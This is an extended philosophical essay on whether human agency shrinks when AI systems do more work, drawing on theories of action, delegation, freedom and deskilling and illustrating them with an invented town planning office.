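# What happens to human agency when machines do more of the work

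## The question and the words it uses

Human agency is people's ability to act for their own reasons and, by acting, shape what happens. Philosophers and social scientists have debated it for decades, mostly considering only people, but machines have recently raised new questions about it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point to AI systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes and propose diagnoses. A person gives such a system a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the steps in between, so more gets done while people do a smaller share of it.

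On the decline view, human agency shrinks as machines do more of the work, because people who do less and decide less have less influence over events, whether or not anything else gains what they lose. Supporters of the transfer view add that the agency people lose passes to the machines. Those who hold the division view think that agency splits. Machines take over the capability to get things done, while people keep the direction, in that they choose the aims, judge the results and can change course.

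Some of the disagreement comes from the word "agency" itself. Ivey Business Journal's *Learning Agency in an AI World* reports on an April 2026 conference at Western University in Canada, where the computer scientist Dan Lizotte recalled that the psychologist Stanley Milgram had written of an "agentic state". Milgram meant the condition of people who merely carry out another person's wishes. Most people now use "agency" to mean something close to the opposite, autonomy. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an office full of AI systems and still disagree about whether its staff have lost their agency.

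### Agency in philosophy and sociology

The modern philosophical discussion of agency starts from intentional action. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. If a man working a pump is asked why he is pumping, he may answer that he is refilling a house's water supply. If he is asked why he is making a clicking noise, he may say that he did not know he was making it. The question then does not apply to the clicking, so he is pumping intentionally and clicking unintentionally, with the same arm movement. The question still applies if he answers "For no particular reason". O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", and it does begin with a question one person can ask another. Anscombe never used the word "agency" in the book,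 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* point out, but most later accounts of agency build on hers or react against it.

Davidson added an account of what a reason is in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. Someone acts for that reason only if the attitude and belief cause the act. Davidson insisted on the cause because someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. For example, an official may have excellent grounds for approving a drawing but sign it only because they want to go home.

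Davidson then asked which events count as a person's actions. He answered that a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. Suppose a man spills his coffee. If he meant to spill it, the act is intentional. If he meant to empty the cup but thought it held tea, spilling the coffee is still his act, though not an intentional one. If someone else jiggles his hand, the spilling is not his act at all.

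The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry treats this as the standard conception. Some critics hold that an agent can start an action for no reason and with no prior intention. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their own desires move them. Alfred Mele replies to criticisms of this kind that the standard theory explains what it is to act at all, and that self-controlled or autonomous action is something more refined. That seems right, and it means that a person who acts foolishly or on poor advice still acts.

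Sociologists have cared less about reasons and more about effects. Giddens (1984), in *The Constitution of Society*, rejected the idea that intentions define agency. For him, an event is someone's doing if she could have acted differently at any point and it would not have happened without her. In an example he borrowed from Davidson, a man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Giddens thought that turning on the light was the man's doing, and that alerting the prowler probably was too. But if the police then catch the prowler and he spends a year in gaol, his imprisonment is not the man's doing, because too much else had to happen in between.

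Two consequences of this account bear on machines. Someone who loses all capability to "make a difference" stops being an agent. Having no choice does not by itself end action, since people under heavy constraint still act and know what they are doing. Giddens also thought that everyday acts keep social arrangements going. People who speak correct English, for example, help to preserve the language, though hardly anyone speaks it for that purpose. His theme was his own version of a remark by Marx, that human beings make history, but not in circumstances of their own choosing.

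In *What Is Agency?*, Emirbayer and Mische (1998) criticise Giddens and others for making agency too much a matter of routine. They define agency as people's engagement with their social surroundings, which both reproduces and transforms those surroundings through habit, imagination and judgement. Habit draws on the past, imagination projects possible futures, and judgement deals with the situation at hand. A town planner lays out a street the way she learned to, pictures the neighbourhood in thirty years, and decides this morning whether a nearby stream is likely to flood. Every act combines all three in some proportion, and even habit counts as agency because it takes attention and effort.

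A workable definition of agency is acting on one's own reasons in a way that shapes what happens. It combines the philosophers' emphasis on reasons with the sociologists' emphasis on effects. A man who writes careful letters to an office that burns them unread is not exercising agency in this sense, because his letters have no effect. Neither is a hiker whose sneeze sets off an avalanche, because he didn't sneeze for a reason.

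Groups can have agency too, although theorists find this harder to account for. Emirbayer and Mische concede that their framework, which is based on the individual self, does not easily fit firms and states. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group made up of agents can itself be capable of agency. A council that debates whether to build a road, votes to build it and can give its reasons seems to be an example.

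### Capability, direction and participation

Capability is what a person, a machine or the two together can bring about, whoever chooses the aim. (Giddens uses the word more narrowly, for a person's own power to act.) A highly skilled cabinetmaker in a prison workshop has great capability, even though the guards decide what he makes.

An heir with a good steward is in the reverse position. She cannot tell wheat from barley and does no work on the estate, but she tells the steward to keep the woods and rent the farms to local families, reads his accounts every spring, and can overrule or dismiss him. This is direction, which means choosing the aims, judging results against them, and being able to change course. Each element depends on the others. She needs the accounts to know whether the woods are still standing, and that knowledge would do her little good if she could not overrule the steward.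 Anscombe raised a related puzzle about a man who directs a project without seeing it. He seems to know what is going on because he ordered it, and the puzzle is what he knows if nobody carries out his orders. The heir's arrangement is a form of delegation, in which one party gives another a task within limits that the first can set and withdraw.

Participation is people's share of all the deciding and doing. A voter in a town of 40,000 voters has a one-in-40,000 share in choosing the council. If the electorate doubles, her share halves, even though she votes just as before. Whatever direction the vote provides belongs to the voters as a group.

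High participation does not guarantee direction, even when no machines are involved. Giddens describes a model of housing in which coins of two kinds lie at random on a chessboard. Each coin moves until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up sharply segregated. He calls this result "everyone's doing and no one's". If the coins stand for households, people make every move, but nobody has chosen or wanted the segregation.

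### A planning office in numbers

The test case here is a town council, invented to keep the numbers simple. Its planning office has five planners, who together work 8,000 hours a year. The office draws up 100 plans a year for places such as housing sites, junctions and parks. The planners do 90% of the work on these plans, and ordinary mapping software does the other 10%.

The council then buys an AI system. The office now uses the same 8,000 hours to draw up 2,000 plans a year, each as good as the old ones. The planners work as hard as before and still contribute 90 plans' worth of work. The human share is the human work divided by all the work, so it falls from 90 ÷ 100, or 90%, to 90 ÷ 2,000, or 4.5%. The table adds a third case, in which the council doesn't buy the system and halves everyone's hours to save money.

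| | Planners' hours | Plans | Human work (in plans' worth) | Machine work (in plans' worth) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system | 8,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| With the AI system | 8,000 | 2,000 | 90 | 1,910 | 4.5% |
| Hours halved, no AI system | 4,000 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Either the share or the amount of work people do can change without the other. The AI system sharply reduces the planners' share but not the amount they do, while the budget cut halves the amount and leaves the share unchanged. More generally, if people's work stays fixed while machine work keeps growing, the human share falls towards zero although nobody does any less. It would be accurate to report that people now do under 5% of the town's planning, even in a year when no planner did less work.

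The table makes the questionable assumption that an hour spent checking the system's drawings is equal to an hour spent making them. The planners used to have 80 hours for each plan and now have four, and they may not exercise as much judgement in four hours of reading as they did in 80 hours of drawing. If they don't, the amount of human work has also fallen, and the table doesn't show it.

Neither column shows who decides. The councillors in one town might tell the office to put new homes within walking distance of the station and to keep building off the flood meadow, then check a sample of plans against those aims and send bad ones back. Those in another town might approve whatever the system produces, in the order it arrives. The human share of the drawing work would be 4.5% in both towns, but only the first council would have direction. The old 90% did not guarantee direction either.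 If a national ministry had dictated every plan, the five planners would have been in much the same position as the cabinetmaker.

### Why agency does not add up

The table shows people's share of the work falling from 90% to 4.5%. Shares of work can be calculated because work has a unit, here the plan's worth. Agency has no such unit, so the table can't show how much of it people held or now hold. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler, and Davidson counts this as one action under four descriptions. Anscombe asked whether a man pumping poisoned water into a house performs as many actions as there are true descriptions of what he is doing. A planner who initials a drawing also approves a road and sends lorries past a school. To add up her agency, we would first have to decide whether to count that as one action or three.

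The portions also don't add up to a fixed total. For Davidson, agency is a relation between a person and an event, and several people can have that relation to the same event. Suppose a new road needs both a planner's design and a councillor's vote. If either were missing, there would be no road, so both people pass Giddens's test in full. If we used percentages, we would have to give each of them 100%. Giddens criticised a well-known account of power for treating it as zero-sum, so that one side gains only what the other loses. If agency is not zero-sum either, the 1,910 plans' worth of machine work does not by itself reduce the planners' agency.

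Chai and Railton add that agency has several dimensions, including representing the world, having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. They suggest describing each agent's profile across these dimensions rather than ranking agents on a single scale. It would be odd, for example, to ask whether a chess champion who cannot plan a week has more agency overall than a good organiser who loses every game.

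People who think the share matters may reasonably answer that a town reflects its people less when most of what shapes it comes from elsewhere, whatever philosophers conclude about units. This worry's strength depends on whose aims the other plans follow. It stands if they follow the vendor's aims or no one's. But if they carry out aims the townspeople chose, the town may reflect its people more than before, just as a large, well-run estate reflects the heir.

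The phrase "less agency" still has meaning. On any of these accounts, a councillor who could once stop a road from being built and no longer can has lost some agency. But such comparisons hold in only one respect at a time, and they need evidence about what people can still do, which a ratio does not provide.

### What each view would have to show

Anyone who argues that human agency has declined must show more than a fall in people's share of the work. In the town, they have to point to something that planners, councillors or residents could once do for their own reasons and now cannot, such as blocking a road or designing one when the system is down. They also have to weigh that loss against any gains. Residents who never had a plan for their own street, for example, may now have five to choose from.

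Supporters of the transfer view must show the same human loss, and also that the machine acts on reasons of its own, in a sense close enough to the human one for the word "agency" to fit both. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of current AI agents. Even if a machine had goals of its own, supporters would still have to show that its gain in agency is connected to the human loss, because agency is not a fixed stock and a gain for the machine does not prove that people have lost anything.

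Supporters of the division view can accept the whole fall from 90% to 4.5%, but they must show that people keep direction despite it, meaning that people who spend four hours on a plan, and councillors who spend a few minutes, can still set aims, tell good results from bad and change course when needed. The view fails if direction depends on participation, for instance because nobody can judge a plan without having drawn many. Supporters also have to say who keeps direction, since the planners, the councillors and the residents may not want the same town.

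## When something done by another is still one's own act

If an AI system designs every part of a new road and the council approves it, the minutes will record that the council decided to build the road. All three views depend on whether that is true in more than a legal sense. If nothing done by another could be one's own act, all delegation would reduce human agency, and the decline view would be true by definition. If delegated acts always counted as one's own, people could hand over everything without losing any agency. Supporters of the transfer view also need to know when delegation reduces people's agency.

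People delegated work long before they had machines to give it to, and much of the relevant philosophy concerns attorneys, guardians and doctors.

### Authors and proxies

Thomas Hobbes gave an influential account in *Leviathan* in the seventeenth century. He called the person who does a deed on someone's behalf the "actor" and the person who owns the deed the "author". The actor has authority if the author had the right to do the deed and gave him permission to do it. An attorney who signs a lease with a client's authority binds her as firmly as if she had signed it herself.

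An attorney's authority goes only as far as his client's instructions. If she sent him to rent a house and he buys a ship, the purchase is not her act, and a seller who never asked about his instructions took that risk himself. If the attorney made up his authority, the deal binds only him, because he is its only author.

Hobbes limited who can be an author. A bridge can have an overseer who acts for it, but it cannot authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority comes from the bridge's owner or governor. Children and people who have lost their reason can have guardians, but they become authors of what a guardian does only if they later have the use of reason and judge the act reasonable. An act can therefore become someone's own after it is done, which matters for councils, which often approve work that someone else has already finished.

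Authorisation was a new idea in *Leviathan*. Springborg (2007) notes that Hobbes's earlier political works, from 1640 and 1642, never suggest that one person can authorise another's action. He needed the idea for his theory of government. Pomona College's *Authorization* (2013), a seminar outline, pairs the chapter on authorisation with the covenant in which people confer all their power on one ruler or assembly. Hobbes held that people who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does, and so must answer for it. He did not let subjects take that authority back. A subject could therefore have to answer for every law of the realm without having influenced any of them.

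The psychologist Albert Bandura started from influence instead. He distinguished three kinds of agency: personal, in which people act for themselves; proxy, in which they get someone with more skill or power to act for them; and collective, in which they act together. A woman whose roof leaks can mend it herself, hire a roofer, or join her neighbours in re-roofing the terrace. Bandura observed that people often use proxies for things they could learn to do, because doing them is a burden. They then depend on the proxy's competence and favour, and sometimes never acquire the skill. The town's residents combine proxy and collective agency, because they act through councillors, who act as a body and through a machine.

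Bandura counted hiring a roofer as exercising agency, which seems right. But if a roofer goes to the wrong address and repairs the roof by mistake, the homeowner gets a dry house without having done anything. An account of delegation has to distinguish these cases.

### Guidance without intervention

Frankfurt's 1978 paper "The Problem of Action" distinguishes actions by whether the person guides the movement while it is happening, whereas Davidson had looked for the causes that come before an action. Frankfurt called behaviour purposive if some mechanism stands ready to correct it when something threatens to push it off course. For a movement to be an action, on his account, the person must be the one who stands ready to correct it. A person's pupils behave purposively when they widen in dim light, but the person does not guide them, so their widening is not an action.

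Frankfurt's best-known example is a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver likes the speed and direction, so he touches nothing. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under his guidance, because he is prepared to step in and in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, stresses that the person only has to be able to make corrections, even if he never makes any.

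This is encouraging for supporters of the division view, since a planner who lets an AI system run may be in the coasting driver's position. But the driver is watching the road, knows what the brake does and has a foot near it. If he fell asleep, he would no longer be guiding the car, even if it followed exactly the same path down the hill. Similarly, if a council rejects no plans for a year, the councillors may have checked every plan and been satisfied, or they may never have looked.

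Being able to intervene is also not enough to make something one's own act. When a physiotherapist lifts a patient's arm, the patient could stop her at any moment, but she is the one lifting it. Di Nucci discusses an example from one of Frankfurt's earlier papers, in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, so Black never has to intervene. Di Nucci suggests in passing that, on the guidance account, Black seems to take part in the killing anyway, because he could have intervened. By the same reasoning, a referee who can stop a match would be playing in it, which stretches the idea of acting a long way.

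Di Nucci argues that if Black did take over Jones's brain, Jones would not be acting at all, any more than a policeman's baton acts. He also considers a milder case, in which Black grabs the steering wheel just long enough to get the car onto the right exit and then lets Jones drive on. Much delegation resembles this, in that one person briefly chooses the goal and another does nearly all the skilled work of reaching it.

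### Getting what one would have chosen

The coasting driver can at least brake, but many people who rely on others have no way to intervene. The economist Amartya Sen thought such people could still be free. In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), he distinguished effective power, which people have when things go as they would choose, from control, which they have when they bring those things about themselves.

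Sen illustrated the difference with an unconscious patient who would refuse a certain treatment. A companion who knows this refuses it on the patient's behalf, and the doctors comply, though they think this lowers the chances of recovery. The patient controls nothing, but what happens still depends on what the patient would want. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) recalls a more ordinary example of Sen's, in which police prevent street crime. Someone who does not want to be mugged gets what she wants, although the police do all the work.

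Sen is better known for the word "capability", which he used in another sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains it as real access to valuable "beings and doings", such as good health or loving relationships. In Sen's sense, capability belongs to a person whose life can go well or badly. An AI system could therefore greatly increase a town's capability, in the sense used here, without making its residents any better able to live as they wish.

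The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen sometimes counted people as free when their preferences merely happened to be satisfied. Pettit accepts the principle behind the objection, that people are free only if they get what they prefer because they prefer it. Suppose the residents want a park and the AI system gives them one because parks are the easiest thing to draw. They have their park, but they had no power over whether they got it.

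Pettit adds that the outcome must follow people's preference, whatever it is. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. A council could test whether its system follows preferences in this way by asking it for two plans of the same field, one to house as many families as possible and one to keep the land open, and comparing them.

People's preferences can also have an effect when nobody consults them. Pettit describes people who go along with an arrangement only because it gives them what they want, and who would review it if it stopped doing so. He calls their control "virtual". The heir who reads her steward's accounts each spring and changes nothing has this kind of control, much like the driver on the hill.

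Sugden (2008), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, counts himself among several critics who think Sen's best-known theorem on liberty misdescribes it. One point at issue is whether liberty requires people to make the choice themselves, or only that the outcome match what they would have chosen. The difference matters for agency because an unconscious patient who never left instructions is not acting, however faithfully the companion chooses for her. If she signed a refusal last year, she acted then, and the doctors are now carrying out her decision. Effective power is more than luck, but it isn't agency unless the person has acted in some way.

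### Depending on someone's goodwill

Pettit also asks what happens when people get what they want only because someone more powerful lets them. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, perhaps on a whim, spends his fortune on his poorest subjects. The ruler brings in teachers, subsidises helicopters and flies the sick to the best hospitals abroad. Nobody has to accept any of this. Pettit still denies that these people are fully free, because the ruler can stop whenever he likes. He then supposes that they can get more by flattering the ruler and his favourites. They might live better that way, but the flattery would seriously damage their standing as persons.

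In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash recounts another of Pettit's examples, Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora does much as she pleases, within the customs of her time, because her husband allows it. He bans only macaroons, and she can hide those in her skirts.

A council could be in Nora's position. Suppose its AI system follows its aims perfectly, but the company that sells the system can change the software or withdraw it at a month's notice, and the council has no other way to draw up a plan. The councillors then choose the town's future only as long as the company lets them. They would depend less on the company if they had a binding contract, a rival supplier, or a few planners who could still do the work themselves.

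Pettit offered his argument as a defence of Sen, but according to Qizilbash, Sen took it as a serious objection. Even so, in *Reply*, Sen (2001) thanked Pettit and two other commentators for defending him in some respects and challenging him in others. Qizilbash sets out Sen's answer, which uses the example of a disabled woman. She cannot leave her house without help. She can go out whenever she likes if kind volunteers always help her, or if she employs servants who have to obey her. Pettit must call her unfree even when the volunteers help. Sen replies that this overlooks an obvious difference, since with their help she can get out. Qizilbash suggests that Sen could also recognise an advantage in having servants, if relying on volunteers would damage her self-respect.

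When a woman visits a friend with a volunteer's help, she goes for her own reasons and she gets there, so Sen seems right about any single visit. Pettit worries about whether she can count on going next week, and what she will do to make sure of it. If she stops visiting a friend whom the volunteers dislike, dependence has already reduced her agency, even though nobody has refused her anything.

### Acting together with a machine

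An attorney can understand his client's instructions and ask her what she meant. Philosophers disagree about whether machines understand anything, so theories of human control over machines often focus on how a machine's behaviour depends on people.

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. A car that brakes for children on foot but not for children in wheelchairs fails this condition, even if someone is holding a remote control. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace the system's behaviour to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold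 her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to handle the controls. Santoni de Sio has also worked on truck platoons, which are convoys of partly automated lorries. Their drivers have both "distal" reasons, such as delivering fruit before it spoils, and "proximal" ones, such as braking now because a car has cut in. A platoon could serve a driver's distal reasons well while leaving her no say over the braking.

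Tracing is too weak a requirement to protect a particular person's agency. The person who understands the system may be an engineer at the company that built it. In that case, a human being would have meaningful control, but the council would not.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes a person and an automated system working together as collaborators of unequal rank. The machine pursues goals within a limited domain, while people set those goals, supervise the machine and can stop it or change what it does. On this view, a person and an automated car make a trip together, on the person's initiative.

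An article from the Prindle Institute compares using self-driving software to sharing the reins with another person. In its example, Charlie, the adult in charge, remains responsible for a risky activity even though he does not fully control how it unfolds. The article concedes that accidents often happen quickly and that intervening can make them worse. This difficulty contributes to the debate about "responsibility gaps", or harms for which nobody seems responsible.

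Even in a joint action, one can ask which parts belong to the person. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. They also distinguish control over a thing from getting what one wants, since a farmer who cannot cook can have a great harvest and still go hungry. This idea of levels fits well with Davidson's point that an act may be intentional under only some descriptions. For example, a passenger who tells a driverless car to take her to the station goes there intentionally, but she does not intentionally overtake a bus on the way.

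### Four conditions and four cases

These accounts suggest four conditions for delegating without losing agency. People must authorise the work and set some limits on it. They must understand what they are asking for and roughly what could go wrong. The work must respond to their reasons, so that it would turn out differently if they wanted something different. They must also be able to revoke the arrangement or change its course without the delegate's permission. The table applies these conditions to four people or groups who rely on someone or something else.

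| Who delegates | Authorisation | Understanding | Responsiveness to their reasons | Power to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general who orders the capture of a bridge | Yes, within her orders | Of the aim and the forces, not of every move | Yes, if her officers adapt to serve the aim | While messages get through |
| A woman who leaves money to a trustee | Yes, through the trust deed | Good when she signed | To the reasons she wrote down | None after her death |
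| A passenger in a driverless car | Yes, for the trip | Of the destination, with little grasp of the driving | Over the destination and stops | Can end the trip, but rarely in time to prevent a crash |
| A council that approves plans unread | Yes, by vote | Almost none | Only by luck | In law, but with no way to tell when to use it |

The general meets the test most easily. She does not need to know which soldier will cross the bridge first. If the river rises and a colonel sends boats, he is serving her reason for wanting the bridge, and the capture is her act as well as his. If the soldiers loot a village on the way, they have gone beyond her orders, so the looting is not her act, though people may rightly blame her for failing to prevent it. Once the radio fails, she is more like a driver coasting without brakes, because she can no longer call off the attack.

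In a trust, the agency of both the giver and the beneficiary might be at stake. Suppose the woman leaves the money for her grandson's education. When the trustee pays the school fees, he carries out her decision, but she cannot respond if the school turns out to be bad. The grandson is alive to complain, and a court can make the trustee pay whether or not he likes the boy, so the boy doesn't depend on goodwill in Pettit's sense. But he has no agency in the matter, because at six he has authorised nothing and is no more the author of the trustee's investments than Hobbes's children are of what their guardians do.

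The passenger meets the conditions for the journey as a whole if she can change the destination or get out, but she does not meet them for the driving. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* discusses a driver who cannot avoid a pedestrian who suddenly runs out, but who could have chosen another route earlier. The paper argues that an ability people had before they acted can satisfy the requirement that they could have done otherwise. The passenger's decision to get into the car might likewise count when others judge whether she is responsible for a crash, but it gives her no control over the steering once she is on the road.

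The council votes, its vote binds the town, and it can cancel the contract, so in Hobbes's terms it is plainly the author of every road. But the councillors have stopped reading the plans and do not know what they are approving. Their decision to stop reading is almost the only thing they have done for their own reasons. If a plan suits the town, they have been lucky, like the owner of the roof that someone mended by mistake.

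A council that never looks at its human planners' drawings has the same problem, so using a machine does not in itself cause it, although 2,000 plans a year are much harder to read than 100. Residents lose control too. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that bypassing public deliberation on important decisions leaves the people affected without meaningful control, and that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they no longer see as legitimate. Councillors who set clear aims and checked a sample of plans against them could meet all four conditions for the town's overall layout, though not for every kerb.

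Responsiveness has the widest support of the four conditions, since Sen, Pettit and the tracking condition all require it in some form. Theorists disagree about whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, so a system that refuses a corrupt mayor's order may be tracking the right reasons. The refusal still reduces the mayor's agency, though most people would welcome that.

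Authorisation is more open to dispute, because Sen's patient may never have given any. Hobbes might let the patient approve the treatment on waking. That could make the decision the patient's own in Hobbes's sense, but the approval would come too late to influence it.

Theorists also disagree about how much understanding is enough. A strict standard would stop people from hiring surgeons, while a lax one would excuse the council that doesn't read. A reasonable middle position is that people must understand enough to recognise a result they did not want. This becomes harder if they have lost the skill of doing the work themselves.

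These accounts differ most over the power to revoke. Frankfurt's account requires that people can intervene during the act, and Pettit's argument implies that this ability must not depend on anyone's favour. Sen's patient has no such ability. Nor did Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. When they kept him tied, they were carrying out his decision, though he could no longer change it. This suggests that a particular act can be one's own even if one cannot revoke it.

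Direction differs from authorship because it includes being able to change course. Ulysses gave up that ability when he had himself tied to the mast, but only for a short stretch of sea, and he knew what he was refusing. A council that signed an unbreakable thirty-year contract for roads might still be the author of those built in the first year. The roads built in the thirtieth year might follow the same aims, but the councillors then in office could not change them, however much the town had changed.

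## Whether losing skills means losing agency

A council may have every legal right to cancel its AI contract and still employ nobody who can tell a bad plan from a good one. The planners who used to draw streets have retired, and their replacements have only ever checked the system's drawings. This worry leads to the first argument for the decline view, which has three premises:

1. People gain and keep abilities by using them.
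2. Delegating a task takes away occasions to use the abilities it calls for.
3. People need some of these abilities to act for themselves or to supervise whoever acts for them.

The conclusion is that human agency shrinks as people delegate more. Researchers can test the first two premises by measuring what people can do before and after they start to delegate. The third is harder to test because it depends on which abilities agency requires. It also leaves a gap in the argument, since the abilities people lose might not be the ones agency requires. The heir with the good steward, for example, could forget how to milk a cow and still direct the estate exactly as before.

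### Hegel, Bainbridge and Vallor

The idea that people weaken themselves by handing over work is much older than computers. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel describes two people who fight because each wants the other to recognise him as independent. One fears death and gives in, becoming the bondsman of the other, his lord. The bondsman then works on things that the lord only enjoys. He has to put off his own desires and give a lasting shape to something outside himself, and he comes to recognise himself in what he has made. The lord looks independent but relies on the bondsman for both goods and recognition, and the recognition is worth little to him because he does not regard the bondsman as an equal.

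People who use machines are only partly like the lord in Hegel's story of the lord and the bondsman. Hegel's lord and bondsman are both conscious and fight over recognition, whereas a council doesn't need its software's respect. But Hegel also thought that work forms the worker, so someone who never works misses that formation, and this part does apply to people who leave work to machines. The lord is therefore more like the new planner, who never learns to draw a street, than the old one, who forgets how.

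*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a practical version of the problem in factories and on flight decks. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operators with the rest, which usually means watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may have become a beginner again. Operators also take over only when something has probably already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

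Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom lessons without practice are not enough. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

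People monitoring a machine cannot keep up their attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer was given the job because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, so the operator cannot check each decision in real time. At best, he can judge whether the decisions are acceptable overall, and if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how he could judge even that.

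Bainbridge suggested partial remedies, such as having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might require the most spending on training. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

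Her argument strongly supports the part of the third premise about supervision, but it assumes that machines sometimes fail. If a plant could never fail, nobody would need the skill to take control of it.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the worry to moral skills. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, Green credits her with the idea of moral deskilling, which he defines as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applied the idea to armed forces that use autonomous systems. An officer who has never had to decide whether to hold fire, for example, may weigh lives poorly when a machine refers the decision to her. Vallor thinks practical wisdom requires moral skills, but she also thinks technology could help people improve them.

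Moral deskilling would matter more for agency than the loss of most technical skills, because people use moral judgement to choose their aims. A councillor doesn't need to know how to design a road junction, but she does need some sense of whether a faster road is worth the loss of a family's garden. But people also make moral decisions at home and among friends, so delegating some decisions at work removes only part of their practice. The second premise is therefore weaker for moral skills than for landing an aircraft, which pilots cannot practise in everyday life.

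### Skills that people can afford to lose

Sailors used to find their position by measuring the height of the sun and stars with a sextant. A skipper who relies on GPS may not know how to do this. She still decides to sail to Lisbon for her own reasons, and she gets there more reliably than most navigators of the past. If the signal failed, she would be in trouble, so she would be wise to carry a backup. But while it lasts, she is acting for herself as much as any sailor with a sextant.

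A skipper who cannot tell when the position on his screen is absurd would sail on even if the receiver put him in deep water while he could see waves breaking on rocks ahead. He lacks the ability to recognise a wrong result, which is different from the ability to calculate the right one. The GPS example shows that people can lose the ability to calculate without losing agency, but it does not show that they can do without the ability to recognise errors.

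*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) draws a more general distinction between tasks, skills and formative practices. A task is obsolete when most people no longer need to do it, as with grinding grain or navigating by the stars. A skill is obsolete when it is no longer worth teaching widely, though specialists may keep it or people may still use it to spot errors. For example, doctors don't need to work out every risk score by hand, but they should notice when a score makes no clinical sense. A formative practice is an activity that helps people develop some further ability. By writing essays, students learn what counts as evidence and how reasons fit together. AI systems that can write essays make the task easier to avoid but don't give students that understanding.

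Unlike Bainbridge's, Yao's case for learning would apply even if machines made no mistakes. Yao imagines an AI system that carries out every task perfectly once people have specified its goal, constraints and role. The system has no rightful authority to choose purposes, decide whose interests count or settle who must answer for the results. If people still have reason to learn in this case, improvements in AI cannot remove that reason. Yao argues that people would still need five capacities, which the table illustrates with the town.

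| Capacity | What it allows people to do | How its loss might look in the town |
|---|---|---|
| End-setting | State, question and revise goals | The council adopts the system's target of shorter car journeys, and nobody asks whether the town wants it |
| Reason-giving | Justify a result in terms that others can test | A planner can print the system's explanation of a junction but cannot defend the junction at a meeting |
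| Contestability | Challenge a decision and obtain a remedy | Residents may object to a road but cannot find out which assumptions led to it |
| Refusal and revision | Reject or leave the system and rebuild the work | The council cancels its contract and then cannot produce a plan |
| Participation | Develop standards and judgement by working with others | Planners stop arguing over drawings, so newcomers never hear why one is better than another |

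Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution". People still receive plans, essays or decisions, but can no longer explain, challenge or repair them. This can happen even while specialists keep their skills, the system performs well and residents have a formal right of appeal. Better output can hide the problem. A clear report on a site used to be evidence that a planner understood the site. A machine-written report may be just as useful to the builders, but it is not evidence that anyone in the office understands the site. Yao thinks the loss also builds up over time, because each successful delegation can remove another chance to learn how to supervise delegated work.

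Not everyone needs to master everything. Yao compares this to a democracy, where citizens leave lawmaking to representatives but can still criticise and replace them, with the help of journalists, courts and opposition parties. Similarly, a resident who objects to a road needs to reach someone who can explain it and is independent enough to challenge the system. The arrangement fails if everyone assumes somebody else understands the road.

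Yao also accepts that people can safely forget many routines. The concern becomes urgent when the work has serious consequences, people treat its output as evidence of human judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons for the decision, refuse it or have it changed. By this standard, autocomplete in a casual message raises little concern compared with a town plan signed by a planner.

This is a good reply to the simple argument from skill loss, because it explains why a planner's judgement matters more than a skipper's skill with a sextant. It also leaves room for a narrower argument for decline, since people who lost all five capacities would have little direction left. But Yao assumes from the start that the perfect system has no authority over ends, so it follows that people must set them. Yao needs more support for the claim that people learn to set ends by doing the tasks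 that AI takes over. Perhaps a planner would learn as much from comparing ten of the system's drawings as from making one.

Yao distinguishes scaffolding, which helps people exercise judgement, from replacement, which gives them a result and removes the opportunity for judgement. The same tool can do either. Yao's paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often each happens.

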